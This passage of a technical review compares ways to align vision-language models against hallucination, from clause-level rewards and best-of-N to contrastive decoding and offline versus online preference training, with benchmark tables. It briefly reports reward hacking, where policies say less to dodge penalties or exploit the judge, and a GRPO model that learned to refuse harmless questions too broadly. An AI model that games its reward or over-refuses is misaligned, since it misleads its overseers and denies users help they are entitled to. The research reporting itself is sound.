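Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, extended checkable rewards to image descriptions without a reward model. They first built an answer key, DOPA, which records whether each of 160 kinds of object is present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO photographs, for a total of 800,000 entries. COCO's own labels cover fewer kinds of object, so under those labels a policy gets no credit for correctly mentioning an unlisted one.

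A 27B open VLM filled in the key. People then checked 30 random entries for each kind of object. The researchers revised the instructions and repeated the process until a fresh sample had no errors. This test is fairly loose, because a kind of object with 5% of its entries wrong would still pass a given round about one time in five.

The training method, SCAPO, splits each description into clauses and looks up the objects in each one. With the settings that Long and colleagues used, the reward for clause $j$ is

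$$r_j = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it mentions any absent object} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it mentions no object on the list} \\ 1 & \text{if it mentions at least one new object that is present} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats objects already mentioned} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the list includes all the objects in this description of the motorcycle photograph:

| Clause | Reward |
|---|---|
| A motorcycle stands by a wall, | +1 |
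| a helmet rests on its seat, | +1 |
| a woman is riding the motorcycle, | −1 |
| and the scene feels calm. | −0.1 |

SCAPO uses each clause's reward directly as the advantage for that clause's tokens. GRPO would give the whole description one advantage, so if the other descriptions in the group had no errors, it would make the correct clauses about the wall and the helmet less probable along with the false one. SCAPO also gets a training signal from every group, even when all eight descriptions are accurate, because accurate descriptions earn positive rewards without being compared with each other.

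Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on about 320,000 rollouts, containing about two million clauses. Scoring them took only lookups, because the VLM had made the answer key before training began. The training run kept the drift penalty, so the memory total is 126 GB.

The caption score is the harmonic mean of accuracy, the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, and completeness, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. PhD is a set of questions that test for visual hallucination. Higher is better in every column.

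| Training | Caption score, AMBER | Caption score, COCO | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 66.6 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 61.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 64.5 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 72.6 |

GRPO and DAPO used the same answer key as SCAPO but made the descriptions worse, because the policy learned to avoid errors by mentioning less. Long and colleagues also tried using the caption score itself as the reward, with the whole description still sharing one advantage. The policy then mentioned more objects, but the share that were hallucinated rose to 17%. SCAPO's gain therefore probably comes from its clause-level credit, and not just from the better key.

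SCAPO reduces hallucination less than the caption scores suggest. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell only from 4.9% to 4.8%, while coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a difference of six answers out of 96. For yes/no questions, the SCAPO model writes a description before it answers. On AMBER's questions, this step alone raised the original model's accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9%, and SCAPO training added only half a point more. General ability stayed about the same.

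The key also covers only whether an object is present. A clause that mentions a helmet earns the full reward even if it gets the helmet's color wrong or puts it on the wrong side of the motorcycle. In RLHF-V, only 41% of annotators' corrections concerned objects, so most of the errors that people found worth fixing would not affect this reward. Long and colleagues suggest extending the vocabulary as the policy mentions new things, but each new kind of object needs its own instructions and another round of checking. Colors, positions and numbers would need a different kind of key, because there are too many possible claims to list in advance.

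## The case for aligning outputs at inference instead of training

All the proposals so far change the policy's weights. A developer can also leave the weights alone and use more computation each time the model answers, either by generating several answers and keeping the best or by steering the model's choice of words as it writes. This needs no optimizer or gradients for the policy, and the developer can adjust it for each request. But every query needs the extra computation, so the saving depends on how heavily people use the model.

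### Choosing the best of N answers

In best-of-N, the policy samples N answers to the same image and prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the developer returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose the image shows a parked motorcycle, and nine in ten answers describe a rider who isn't there. The chance that at least one of 32 answers doesn't make this mistake is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, but the reward model still has to give that answer the highest score.

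In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues did this without a separate reward model. DPO training had already given them a reward, the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, and they divided it by the number of tokens:

$$S(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}$$

Dividing by the number of tokens corrects a bias toward short answers. If two answers both have an average log-ratio of −0.02 per token, the totals are −1 for 50 tokens and −2 for 100, so the undivided score favors the shorter one. In a test with 64 samples, the answers selected by the undivided score were 7.7 words shorter than average, while those selected by the divided score were 3.9 words longer.

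The table shows the percentage of answers with hallucinations when the 7B model chose among 32 samples and the 12B model among 16.

| Test | 7B, one answer | 7B, best of 32 | 12B, one answer | 12B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | 10.5 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| MHumanEval | 44.5 | 39.7 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| MMHal-Bench | 32.3 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 |

These gains came on top of those from training. RLAIF-V had already cut the 7B model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 44 points, and best-of-32 sampling cut it by another 3.7. The score used to pick the best response also depends on that training, because the policy and the reference model are identical beforehand, so every log-ratio is zero and the score cannot rank responses.

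However, a developer can use another model's score. Yu and colleagues used the 12B model's reward to choose among answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, neither of which they had trained for this test, and both hallucinated less. This is better evidence that selection can replace training the policy, although someone still had to train the 12B model.

A larger N also makes it more likely that the selected answer exploits a flaw in the reward. Some theoretical work therefore considers best-of-N suboptimal and open to reward hacking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) notes that those analyses measure the expected true reward. It proves that a properly tuned best-of-N is optimal for the win rate, which is how often people would prefer its answer in a direct comparison. The proof assumes that the original model and the reward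 model meet minimum standards of quality.

### Contrasting the image with a distorted copy

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) produces only one answer but runs the model twice for each token. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model given an unclear image relies on what usually appears in text. When the researchers added noise to a picture of a black banana, the model increasingly favored "yellow" and "green".

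VCD therefore subtracts the predictions for a noisy image from those for the real one:

$$p_{\mathrm{VCD}}(y_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z(y_t\mid I,x) - \alpha\,z(y_t\mid I',x)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the model's raw score for the next token, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $I'$ is the noisy image, and $\alpha$ is usually 1. Suppose the next word is either "helmet" or "rider". With the real image, "helmet" scores 2.0 and "rider" scores 2.2. With the noisy image, they score 1.0 and 2.5. The contrast gives 2 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 for "helmet" and 2 × 2.2 − 2.5 = 1.9 for "rider", which raises the probability of "helmet" from 45% to 75%.

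Subtraction can also promote nonsense words, so VCD discards any token whose probability with the real image is less than a tenth of the top token's. This cutoff turned out to matter more than the subtraction. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes". The cutoff is 9.12%, so VCD discards "yes" and the model always answers "no", as it would under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

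Leng and colleagues compared VCD with random sampling and found that it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on one part of POPE from 83.3% to 87.7%. Yin and colleagues got 87.1% on the same part with greedy decoding alone. Adding VCD raised this to 88.6%, but mainly by making the model answer "yes" more often. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

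*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta et al., 2026) extended the test to captions of 500 COCO images. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
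| Sampling with VCD's cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD's cutoff alone beat full VCD on all three models, so adding the contrast made the captions worse. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size on LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. VCD also raised the scores of hallucinated object words more often than it lowered them.

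Yu and colleagues report a more favorable result, with VCD lowering LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 48.8% but leaving the rate on MHumanEval unchanged. *ClearSight* (2025), which proposes a rival method, lists a large increase in inference time and less coherent text among VCD's drawbacks.

### Guiding an answer sentence by sentence

Best-of-N wastes good sentences, because one error can spoil an otherwise accurate caption. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, apply the reward during writing instead:

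1. The policy samples $k$ candidates for the next sentence.
2. Two reward models score the text so far together with each candidate.
3. The method keeps the best candidate and discards the others.
4. The policy continues from there until the answer is complete.

Suppose a caption has five sentences, each with a 50% chance of containing an error. A perfect judge choosing among 30 whole captions would find a flawless one 61% of the time. Choosing among five candidates for each sentence, the same judge would produce a flawless caption 85% of the time, and the model would generate only a sixth as much text. In the experiments, choosing among five candidates per sentence did beat choosing among 30 whole captions.

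The score is $w\,r_{\mathrm{hal}} + (1-w)\,r_{\mathrm{rec}}$. The first reward, from a 3B VLM trained on preference pairs, penalizes hallucinated objects. The second uses an object detector to estimate how many of the image's objects the text mentions. A user can change $w$ for each request. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO with 30 candidates per sentence.

| Decoding | Mentioned objects that are absent | Objects in the image that the caption mentions |
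|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| Guided, $w$ = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| Guided, $w$ = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| Guided, $w$ = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| Guided, $w$ = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% |

At $w$ = 0.25, guidance halved the hallucination rate without making the captions less complete. Mañas and colleagues list 9.8% for mDPO on the same measure, so guidance can compete with training. However, that figure comes from the mDPO paper, and the conditions may differ.

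Training the hallucination reward took only about 9 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, though it relied on existing preference data, including the human labels from LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. The reward worked on other policies without retraining. On Llama-3.2-Vision, which had already been through DPO, the hallucination rate fell only from 5.8% to 4.4%, because there were fewer hallucinations left to remove.

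The main drawback is slower captioning. On one A100, an average caption took 1.35 seconds with greedy decoding, 6.8 seconds with 10 candidates per sentence and 14.8 seconds with 30. The tests also covered only objects, not their colors, positions or numbers.

### Rewriting parts of a chain of reasoning

*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) guides the model's reasoning rather than its captions. Jiang, Ni and colleagues first used Qwen3-VL-8B to search for sequences of reasoning steps, such as detecting objects and then drawing a logical conclusion, that reliably led to the right answer. They built a memory bank of about 24,000 questions, each stored with its best sequence, which they call a trajectory.

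When a new question arrives, the method finds similar questions in the bank and combines their trajectories by majority vote. The policy writes one step at a time, following this plan. After each step, it tries rewriting part of the last two steps and decides whether to keep the new version $Y'$ or the current one $Y$. The probability of accepting the rewrite is

$$A = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p_t(Y')\,q(Y\mid Y')}{p_t(Y)\,q(Y'\mid Y)}\right\}$$

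The target $p_t$ measures how desirable a text is, and $q$ corrects for how likely the policy is to propose each version. If the ratio is 0.5, the method accepts the rewrite half the time, so it can occasionally move to a worse version to avoid getting stuck.

The target, which uses no reward model, starts from the policy's own probability for the text, raised to the fourth power. A text twice as probable as another therefore gets 16 times the weight. Further terms penalize words that the image makes less likely, uncertainty about the next word, repetition, and stopping too early.

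Sampling at inference raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on five reasoning benchmarks from 52.0 to 54.3. That matched some of the four versions of the model trained with verifiable rewards, which averaged between 53.0 and 56.1. VL-Rethinker, which has no score on one benchmark, did better than sampling on the other four.

The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues measured it against their own test of the original model. On three benchmarks, that test gave lower scores than the original results, which they also list. Measured against the original results, the average gain across the four benchmarks with both scores falls from about 2.3 points to 0.4.

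Answers took 15 to 18 times as many tokens as greedy decoding, counting each token twice because the model also runs without the image. Without the memory bank, rewriting the whole answer took 22 to 23 times as many and scored 54.6 on average. Compared with rewriting whole answers, the bank therefore saves computation without raising accuracy. The bank does help the step-by-step method, whose scores fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points on three benchmarks when Jiang and colleagues removed the trajectories.

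### When training becomes cheaper

Best-of-32 generates 31 more answers per query than ordinary use. LLaVA-RLHF's PPO run generated about 256,000 rollouts, so the two produce the same number of extra answers after

$$\frac{256{,}000}{31} \approx 8{,}300 \text{ queries}$$

A service with 1,000 queries a day would reach that point in just over a week. The trajectory-guided method, which uses 15 to 18 times the usual number of tokens, would take roughly 15,000 to 18,000 queries if its ordinary answers were as long as the rollouts.

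This calculation counts only generation, leaving out the human comparisons, the training of the reward model, and the scoring and updates during PPO. If generation took a third of the training time, as in one of the video tests described earlier, counting all of that time would move the break-even point to about 25,000 queries. But best-of-N also has to score every answer and keep the scoring model in memory for as long as the service runs. The calculation also assumes that both methods produce equally good answers.

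The comparison depends heavily on which training method the developer would otherwise use. Guided decoding with 30 candidates adds 13.4 seconds of A100 time per caption. RLAIF-V's labeling and training for the 7B model took 432 A100-hours, which equals the extra time for about 116,000 captions. RLHF-V's training took less than 8 A100-hours, or about 2,100 captions, though it also needed human corrections. These figures assume captions are generated one at a time. A busy server could process many requests together, using less A100 time for each.

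### Where inference-time alignment works and where it fails

Inference-time alignment suits low-traffic systems and work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as captioning an archive overnight. It also suits developers who cannot change the model's weights. Best-of-N needs only the finished answers, so it works with a closed model if the developer has a separate reward model and pays for N answers instead of one. VCD and the trajectory-guided method need the model's token probabilities, which a closed service may not provide.

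An assistant that has to reply immediately cannot wait 15 seconds for a caption. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but takes more hardware. More computation does not always help. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) tested nine methods and found improvements of up to around 30%, with the largest gains for small models that already performed well. It also found that VLMs lose focus when they get more computation than a question needs, and that the later part of a long chain of reasoning depends mostly on text rather than the image.

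Selection also cannot supply a right answer that is missing from the samples. If one answer in a thousand is right, 32 samples contain a right one only about 3% of the time. As with self-labeling, an error that appears in every sample survives, and the developer has to change the weights or use a different model to fix it.

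## Whether training on fresh samples earns its extra cost

A developer who decides to change the weights still has to choose where the training answers come from. DPO can learn offline from a stored set of preference pairs, while PPO and GRPO train online, with the policy writing new answers throughout. Supporters of offline training argue that a good set of stored pairs already contains what the policy has to learn, in which case DPO should match online training from the same starting model and preference data. If stored pairs go out of date as the policy changes, as supporters of online training argue, then online training should do better, and its lead should grow as the policy moves further from the stored answers.

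Only a few experiments on VLMs come close to testing these predictions. Neither online nor offline training was consistently better in those on safety and open-ended conversation. On mathematics and logic, one developer raised scores by several points by adding an online stage after an offline one, but the online stage took about 18 times as much GPU time.

### How stored pairs go out of date

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, point out that most preference datasets contain answers from models other than the policy. Even if the policy wrote the answers, they stop matching its behavior as it changes during training. Li and colleagues, who had IRIS learn from its own samples, warn that this mismatch, called distribution shift, can limit improvement and lead to overfitting.

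For example, if the rejected responses in the stored pairs invent a rider on the parked motorcycle, the trained policy may start claiming instead that the rider has just walked away. No stored pair includes that claim as a rejected response, but online training can penalize it as soon as the policy generates it.

The formula for the best policy, from the derivation of DPO, shows why it also matters who wrote the answers. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same image and prompt, it gives

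$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Suppose $b$ is a typical answer from the policy and $a$ comes from another VLM. Both have 100 tokens, and the reference model's log-probability is lower for $a$ by an average of 0.3 per token, or 30 in total. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the reward for $a$ must be 0.1 × 30 = 3 points higher than the reward for $b$ before the best policy writes both equally often. Under the reward model's formula, a 3-point gap means an annotator would prefer $a$ about 95% of the time. A pair that compares $a$ with another equally improbable answer therefore provides little information about the answers the policy actually writes. It can still help if the policy generalizes from it, which is presumably why DPO on other models' answers works.

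OPA-DPO, a 2025 method, tries to avoid this problem by having GPT-4V revise the policy's own answers, so the preferred answer stays close to something the policy would write (*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, 2025). But revision may not be enough by itself. In the RLAIF-V experiments, pairing the policy's rejected answers with human-corrected texts worked much worse than taking both answers from the policy.

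That result supports using the policy's own answers but does not show that they have to be fresh. A developer can sample answers from the starting model once, label them and run ordinary DPO. RLAIF-V went further by collecting new pairs between rounds of training. To justify its extra cost, fully online training has to beat these cheaper options, not just DPO on answers from a dozen other models.

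### PPO and DPO on the same safety data

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made one of the most direct comparisons of PPO and DPO in *SPA-VL*. They built a safety dataset of 100,788 preference pairs, using questions about images that were harmful about half the time. Twelve VLMs wrote the answers. GPT-4V chose the safer and more helpful answer in each pair, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on six different amounts of this data.

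The table shows two of the measures. MM-SafetyBench gives the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, which was 20.54% before training, so lower is better. HelpEval has 265 questions that mostly ask the model to follow instructions or give opinions. GPT-4 judges the answers, and higher scores are better.

| Preference pairs | MM-SafetyBench, PPO | MM-SafetyBench, DPO | HelpEval, PPO | HelpEval, DPO |
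|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.94% | 19.94% | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| 1,000 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| 5,000 | 10.27% | 4.46% | 48.5 | 42.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.32% | 2.53% | 67.6 | 40.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.74% | 0.60% | 52.1 | 45.7 |
| 90,000 | 0.45% | 1.49% | 71.0 | 50.6 |

DPO needed fewer preference pairs than PPO to learn to refuse harmful requests. With 5,000 pairs, its failure rate was less than half of PPO's. The gap was similar on AdvBench, a text-only test. Attacks that add a misleading instruction to the request succeeded 40% of the time after DPO and 86% after PPO. This is probably because PPO depends on a reward model, which is unreliable when trained on few examples.

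With 30,000 pairs, the difference in safety between PPO and DPO almost disappeared. The percentages are consistent with a test of 672 prompts, in which PPO would have failed on five and DPO on four. With 90,000 pairs, PPO would have failed on three and DPO on ten. The paper's main results compare the safest model from each method, DPO with 30,000 pairs and PPO with 90,000, so they don't show DPO's advantage on small datasets.

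PPO did better on HelpEval at every dataset size from 5,000 pairs up, and its 20-point lead at 90,000 is the best evidence for online training in this experiment. But PPO's score fell by 15 points between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs and then rose by 19, which suggests that runs vary a lot. On another helpfulness test, based on questions from Anthropic, both methods scored 70.0 with all the data. Length bias may also have affected the results, since the preferred answers in the dataset were longer on average than the rejected ones (626 against 519).

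PPO's lead on HelpEval was 5.7 points at 5,000 pairs, 26.8 at 10,000, 6.4 at 30,000 and 20.4 at 90,000. This isn't the steady growth that supporters of online training would predict, but the results don't properly test that prediction because they are sorted by the amount of data rather than by how far the policy had moved.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a setting unrelated to sampling could matter more than the choice of algorithm. With 30,000 pairs, training the projector as well as the language model cut DPO's failure rate on MM-SafetyBench from 1.64% to 0.60%. DPO and PPO differed by 0.14 points at that size.

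### Apple's comparison of stored and fresh pairs

PPO and DPO differ in more than the age of the answers. Amirloo and colleagues, at Apple, therefore used the DPO loss throughout and changed the source of the pairs. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B in three ways:

- **Offline:** the 17,000 stored pairs from POVID, in which GPT-4V had added errors to good answers.
- **Online:** pairs of fresh answers from the policy, ranked by the 34B version of LLaVA-1.6.
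- **Mixed:** a stored pair or a fresh pair for each example, with equal probability.

The MMHal-Bench grades below come from a judge that had access to the images. The last column shows the share of objects in a picture that the model mentioned when asked for a full description. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
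| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1% |
| Offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5% |
| Online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5% |
| Mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5% |

Offline training reduced hallucination more, while online training produced better conversation and kept more of the model's general ability. Mixing them preserved most of both advantages. Amirloo and colleagues explain that the POVID pairs target hallucination directly, whereas two fresh samples from the same policy may not differ much in how much they hallucinate.

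However, the labels for the stored pairs came from errors GPT-4V added, while a 34B judge labeled the fresh pairs, so the experiment compares two kinds of feedback as well as old and new answers. The researchers' own method, bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), provides a better control and needs no judge. It takes a good answer, blocks most of the visual tokens and has the model rewrite the end of each sentence. The model tends to invent details when it can't use most of the image, and the result becomes the rejected answer. The offline version generates these answers before training, while the online version uses the current policy to generate them during training.

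With 5,000 examples, moving from the offline version to the online one, which uses fresh rejected answers, raised the MMHal-Bench grade from 2.71 to 2.99. But it lowered the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score from 86.3 to 85.0 and the share of objects mentioned from 75.6% to 74.1%, and POPE hardly changed. Both versions used the same stored preferred answers, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of refreshing those too, as online training normally does.

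The choice of stored dataset had a larger effect than the choice between offline and online training. The same model scored 83.1 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild when trained on 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback and 72.1 when trained on 5,000 from RLHF-V, although the RLHF-V run had a better MMHal-Bench grade (3.35 against 3.00). This 11-point gap between offline runs is nearly three times the gap between offline and online training in the table. A developer with a limited budget may gain more from choosing suitable pairs than from generating new ones.

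### Newer models give a mixed result

The experiments above used models from 2023 and 2024. In a more recent test, Zou and colleagues trained DPO, PPO and GRPO on the same pairs as baselines for PrefMind. In the averages given earlier, PPO led DPO by 1.3 points at 4B and 8B but trailed it at 2B, while GRPO led DPO only at 2B.

These averages don't show a serious failure on SIUO, which tests requests whose danger comes from the combination of the image and the text. SIUO scores whether answers are safe, whether they are effective, and whether they are both.

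| Size | SIUO measure | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Safe | 43.1 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |
| 2B | Effective | 49.7 | 26.3 | 23.4 | 28.1 |
| 2B | Both | 9.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 4B | Safe | 43.7 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 70.7 |
| 4B | Effective | 92.2 | 83.2 | 88.0 | 24.0 |
| 4B | Both | 40.7 | 37.2 | 43.1 | 9.6 |
| 8B | Safe | 51.5 | 53.9 | 52.1 | 61.5 |
| 8B | Effective | 87.4 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 54.1 |
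| 8B | Both | 41.9 | 43.1 | 43.7 | 32.1 |

At 4B, GRPO made many more answers safe but most of them useless. Zou and colleagues suggest that it learned to refuse too broadly, which resembles the reward hacking that Yao and colleagues found when rewards favored refusals. Fresh samples do not prevent this, because if the reward favors refusing a harmless question, each new batch gives the policy more chances to learn to refuse.

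Training on fresh answers did not predict which models would fail. PPO is online, like GRPO, but its results at 4B and 8B were much closer to those of DPO, which is offline. At 2B, all three methods cut effectiveness by more than 20 points, so offline training can also produce a model that refuses too much.

Small changes to an offline method could matter more than switching to PPO. MM-DPO, the MM-RLHF variant of DPO that updates more strongly on clear preferences, averaged 3.8 points lower than ordinary DPO at 2B and 3.4 lower at 4B, but 0.2 higher at 8B. It is therefore hard to treat PPO's 1.3-point lead as a general advantage of online training, particularly since Zou and colleagues were testing a rival method and had less reason to tune the baselines.

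### InternVL3.5, offline first and then online

*InternVL3.5* (2025), a report on a family of open VLMs, gives the clearest figures on cost. It compares Cascade RL, an offline stage followed by an online one, with each stage alone.

The offline stage used mixed preference optimization (MPO), which adds three losses: the DPO loss, a loss based on whether each answer is good or bad on its own, and the ordinary SFT loss, which keeps good answers probable. This stage trained on about 200,000 pairs.

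The online stage used group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO. It computes the advantage in the same way, from a group of rollouts, but uses one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one for each token:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid I,x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If a 100-token answer has become $e^{10}$ times as probable since the policy generated it, the ratio is $e^{10/100}$, or about 1.11. Clipping applies to the whole answer, so one unusual token has less influence.

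The table shows the results for the 8B model. The score is the average over seven tests of mathematics, logic and university-level questions, and one pass is one run through the training data. The last column shows the GPU-hours per point gained over the SFT model.

| Training after SFT | GPU-hours | Average score | Gain | GPU-hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 | – | – |
| MPO (offline) | about 300 | 56.3 | 2.7 | 110 |
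| GSPO (online), one pass | about 5,500 | 57.3 | 3.7 | 1,490 |
| GSPO (online), two passes | about 11,000 | 58.2 | 4.6 | 2,390 |
| MPO, then GSPO | about 5,800 | 60.3 | 6.7 | 870 |

Offline training alone gave almost three quarters of the gain from one online pass, with about a twentieth of the GPU time. Offline training is the obvious choice for a developer with a few hundred GPU-hours. The gap in GPU time was similar in an older text-only comparison, *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). With 100,000 samples each, PPO took 730 GPU-hours and offline training took 65, though the researchers had not fully optimized their PPO system.

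The 300 hours probably understate the time needed by a developer without a suitable dataset, who would also have to sample and label answers. These steps took up most of the total time in RLAIF-V. InternVL3.5's developers reused answers from an existing dataset, and they count being able to share such answers between models as an advantage of offline training.

The results also suggest that offline pairs are not enough. GSPO added 3.7 points when it started from the SFT model and 4.0 when it started from the MPO model. It would have added little to the MPO model if the offline stage had already taught the policy everything that online training could. Together, MPO and GSPO added 6.7 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains (2.7 + 3.7 = 6.4). Running MPO first was also far better than spending another 5,500 hours on a second pass of GSPO.

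The same pattern appeared at other sizes. Across eight models from 1B to 241B, the offline stage added between 1.7 and 3.7 points, and the online stage added another 2.9 to 9.6. The online stage added more than the offline stage in every model except a 30B one. But scores on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, fell during the online stage in five of the eight models, by up to 4 points.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the online stage used different questions. Its developers started from the questions behind the offline pairs and kept those for which 20% to 80% of the stored answers were correct. They then added questions from newer datasets, for a total of about 70,000. The filter makes online training more efficient, because fewer groups of rollouts are all correct or all wrong. Some of the gain attributed to the online stage may therefore come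 from better questions, and nobody tested this by running MPO for longer or on the newer questions.

*InternVL3.5* argues that running MPO before GSPO also makes training more stable. Because MPO learns from stored answers, the policy has less opportunity to exploit the reward. The paper also reports that stronger models trained more stably online, so the improvement from MPO made the GSPO stage less sensitive to the choice of algorithm.

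All seven tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so they don't measure whether people prefer the final model's descriptions or conversation, which is what the preference data in SPA-VL was for.

### What developers chose

Developers' published recipes differ on whether to train on fresh samples. According to Nguyen and colleagues, DPO often matches or exceeds reinforcement learning on benchmarks, but they also list GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 among the systems that used reinforcement learning. Of the open models discussed earlier, Qwen2.5-VL used DPO, GLM used online training and Llama 4 used both. Researchers first applied MPO by itself to InternVL2, and InternVL3.5 kept it and added the online stage.

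These choices are weaker evidence than a controlled test. A developer may pick a method because it already has the software or the data, and it usually publishes only its final recipe. InternVL3.5 is unusual in reporting what each stage achieved alone, but it gives GPU-hours for only one model size.

InternVL3.5's pipeline has three stages (SFT, MPO and GSPO), the same number as LLaVA-RLHF's, and the faster Flash version needs two further steps. However, developers keep fewer models in memory. MPO needs a policy and a reference model, and GSPO as used here needs neither a reference model nor a value model. Full training at 8B takes 144 GB for MPO and 128 GB for GSPO, not counting the copy that generates rollouts.

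InternVL3.5 uses some of the discarded parts elsewhere. A separate critic model chooses the best of several answers to reasoning questions, although the main results leave this step out. The Flash version brings back the reference model as a frozen copy that receives 256 visual tokens for each section of the image. The version in training sometimes receives only 64 and learns to give similar answers. A small router then learns which sections can use the shorter form. This is one way to handle the mismatch between training and use described earlier. The Flash version halved the number of visual tokens, and the 8B model's average over nine tests fell only from 80.2 to 79.8.

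### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would change only the age and source of the answers. Every run would start from the same SFT model, use the same images and prompts, and get its labels from the same judge. All runs would use the DPO loss, and the pairs would come from one of four sources:

1. other VLMs
2. the starting policy, sampled once
3. the policy, sampled again after every few hundred updates
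4. the current policy, sampled at every update

Comparing the first two runs would show how much the source of the answers matters. Comparing the last three would show how fresh the answers have to be. A further run with GRPO and the same judge could measure what the algorithm adds.

For a fair comparison, the researchers would also have to decide whether to give both methods the same number of labels or the same number of GPU-hours. Equal numbers of labels would show how much each method learns per label. If GPU-hours were equal instead, offline training could use the time it saves to sample and label more pairs. One pass of GSPO on InternVL3.5-8B took as long as 18 runs of MPO, or roughly 12 complete runs of RLAIF-V on a 7B model, ignoring differences between GPUs. But adding more stored pairs may bring diminishing returns. In SPA-VL, increasing the data from 30,000 to 90,000 pairs raised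 DPO's HelpEval score by 5 points and did not make the model safer.

To test whether the gap grows, the researchers would save each policy at several fixed Kullback–Leibler divergences from the reference model and have people compare the answers. They could not rely on the judge that supplied the labels, because online training gives the policy more opportunities to exploit that judge. They would need to test open-ended descriptions and conversation as well as mathematics, and to repeat each run several times, since PPO's scores in SPA-VL varied by more than 15 points.

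Repeating the runs takes the most compute. At InternVL3.5's rates, three one-pass online runs of an 8B model would take about 16,500 GPU-hours, compared with 900 for three offline runs. If pairs from occasional resampling worked as well as fully fresh ones at every distance, developers could generate and label answers in large batches between rounds instead of during training.

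## What the benchmark scores show about alignment quality

Many of the cheaper methods have better hallucination scores than LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained with the full pipeline. But a model can lower its hallucination rate either by reading images more accurately or by making fewer claims, and several standard tests do not distinguish between the two. The scores can therefore improve without the model becoming more useful or more honest.

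### Measures that disagree about the same model

After RLHF, the average MMHal-Bench grade of LLaVA-RLHF 7B rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but its hallucination rate went from 0.67 to 0.68. Across the benchmark's 96 questions, that is about 28 more grade points in total and one more answer with a hallucination. Only grades below 3 count as hallucinations, so an answer can improve from 0 to 2, or from 4 to 6, without changing the rate.

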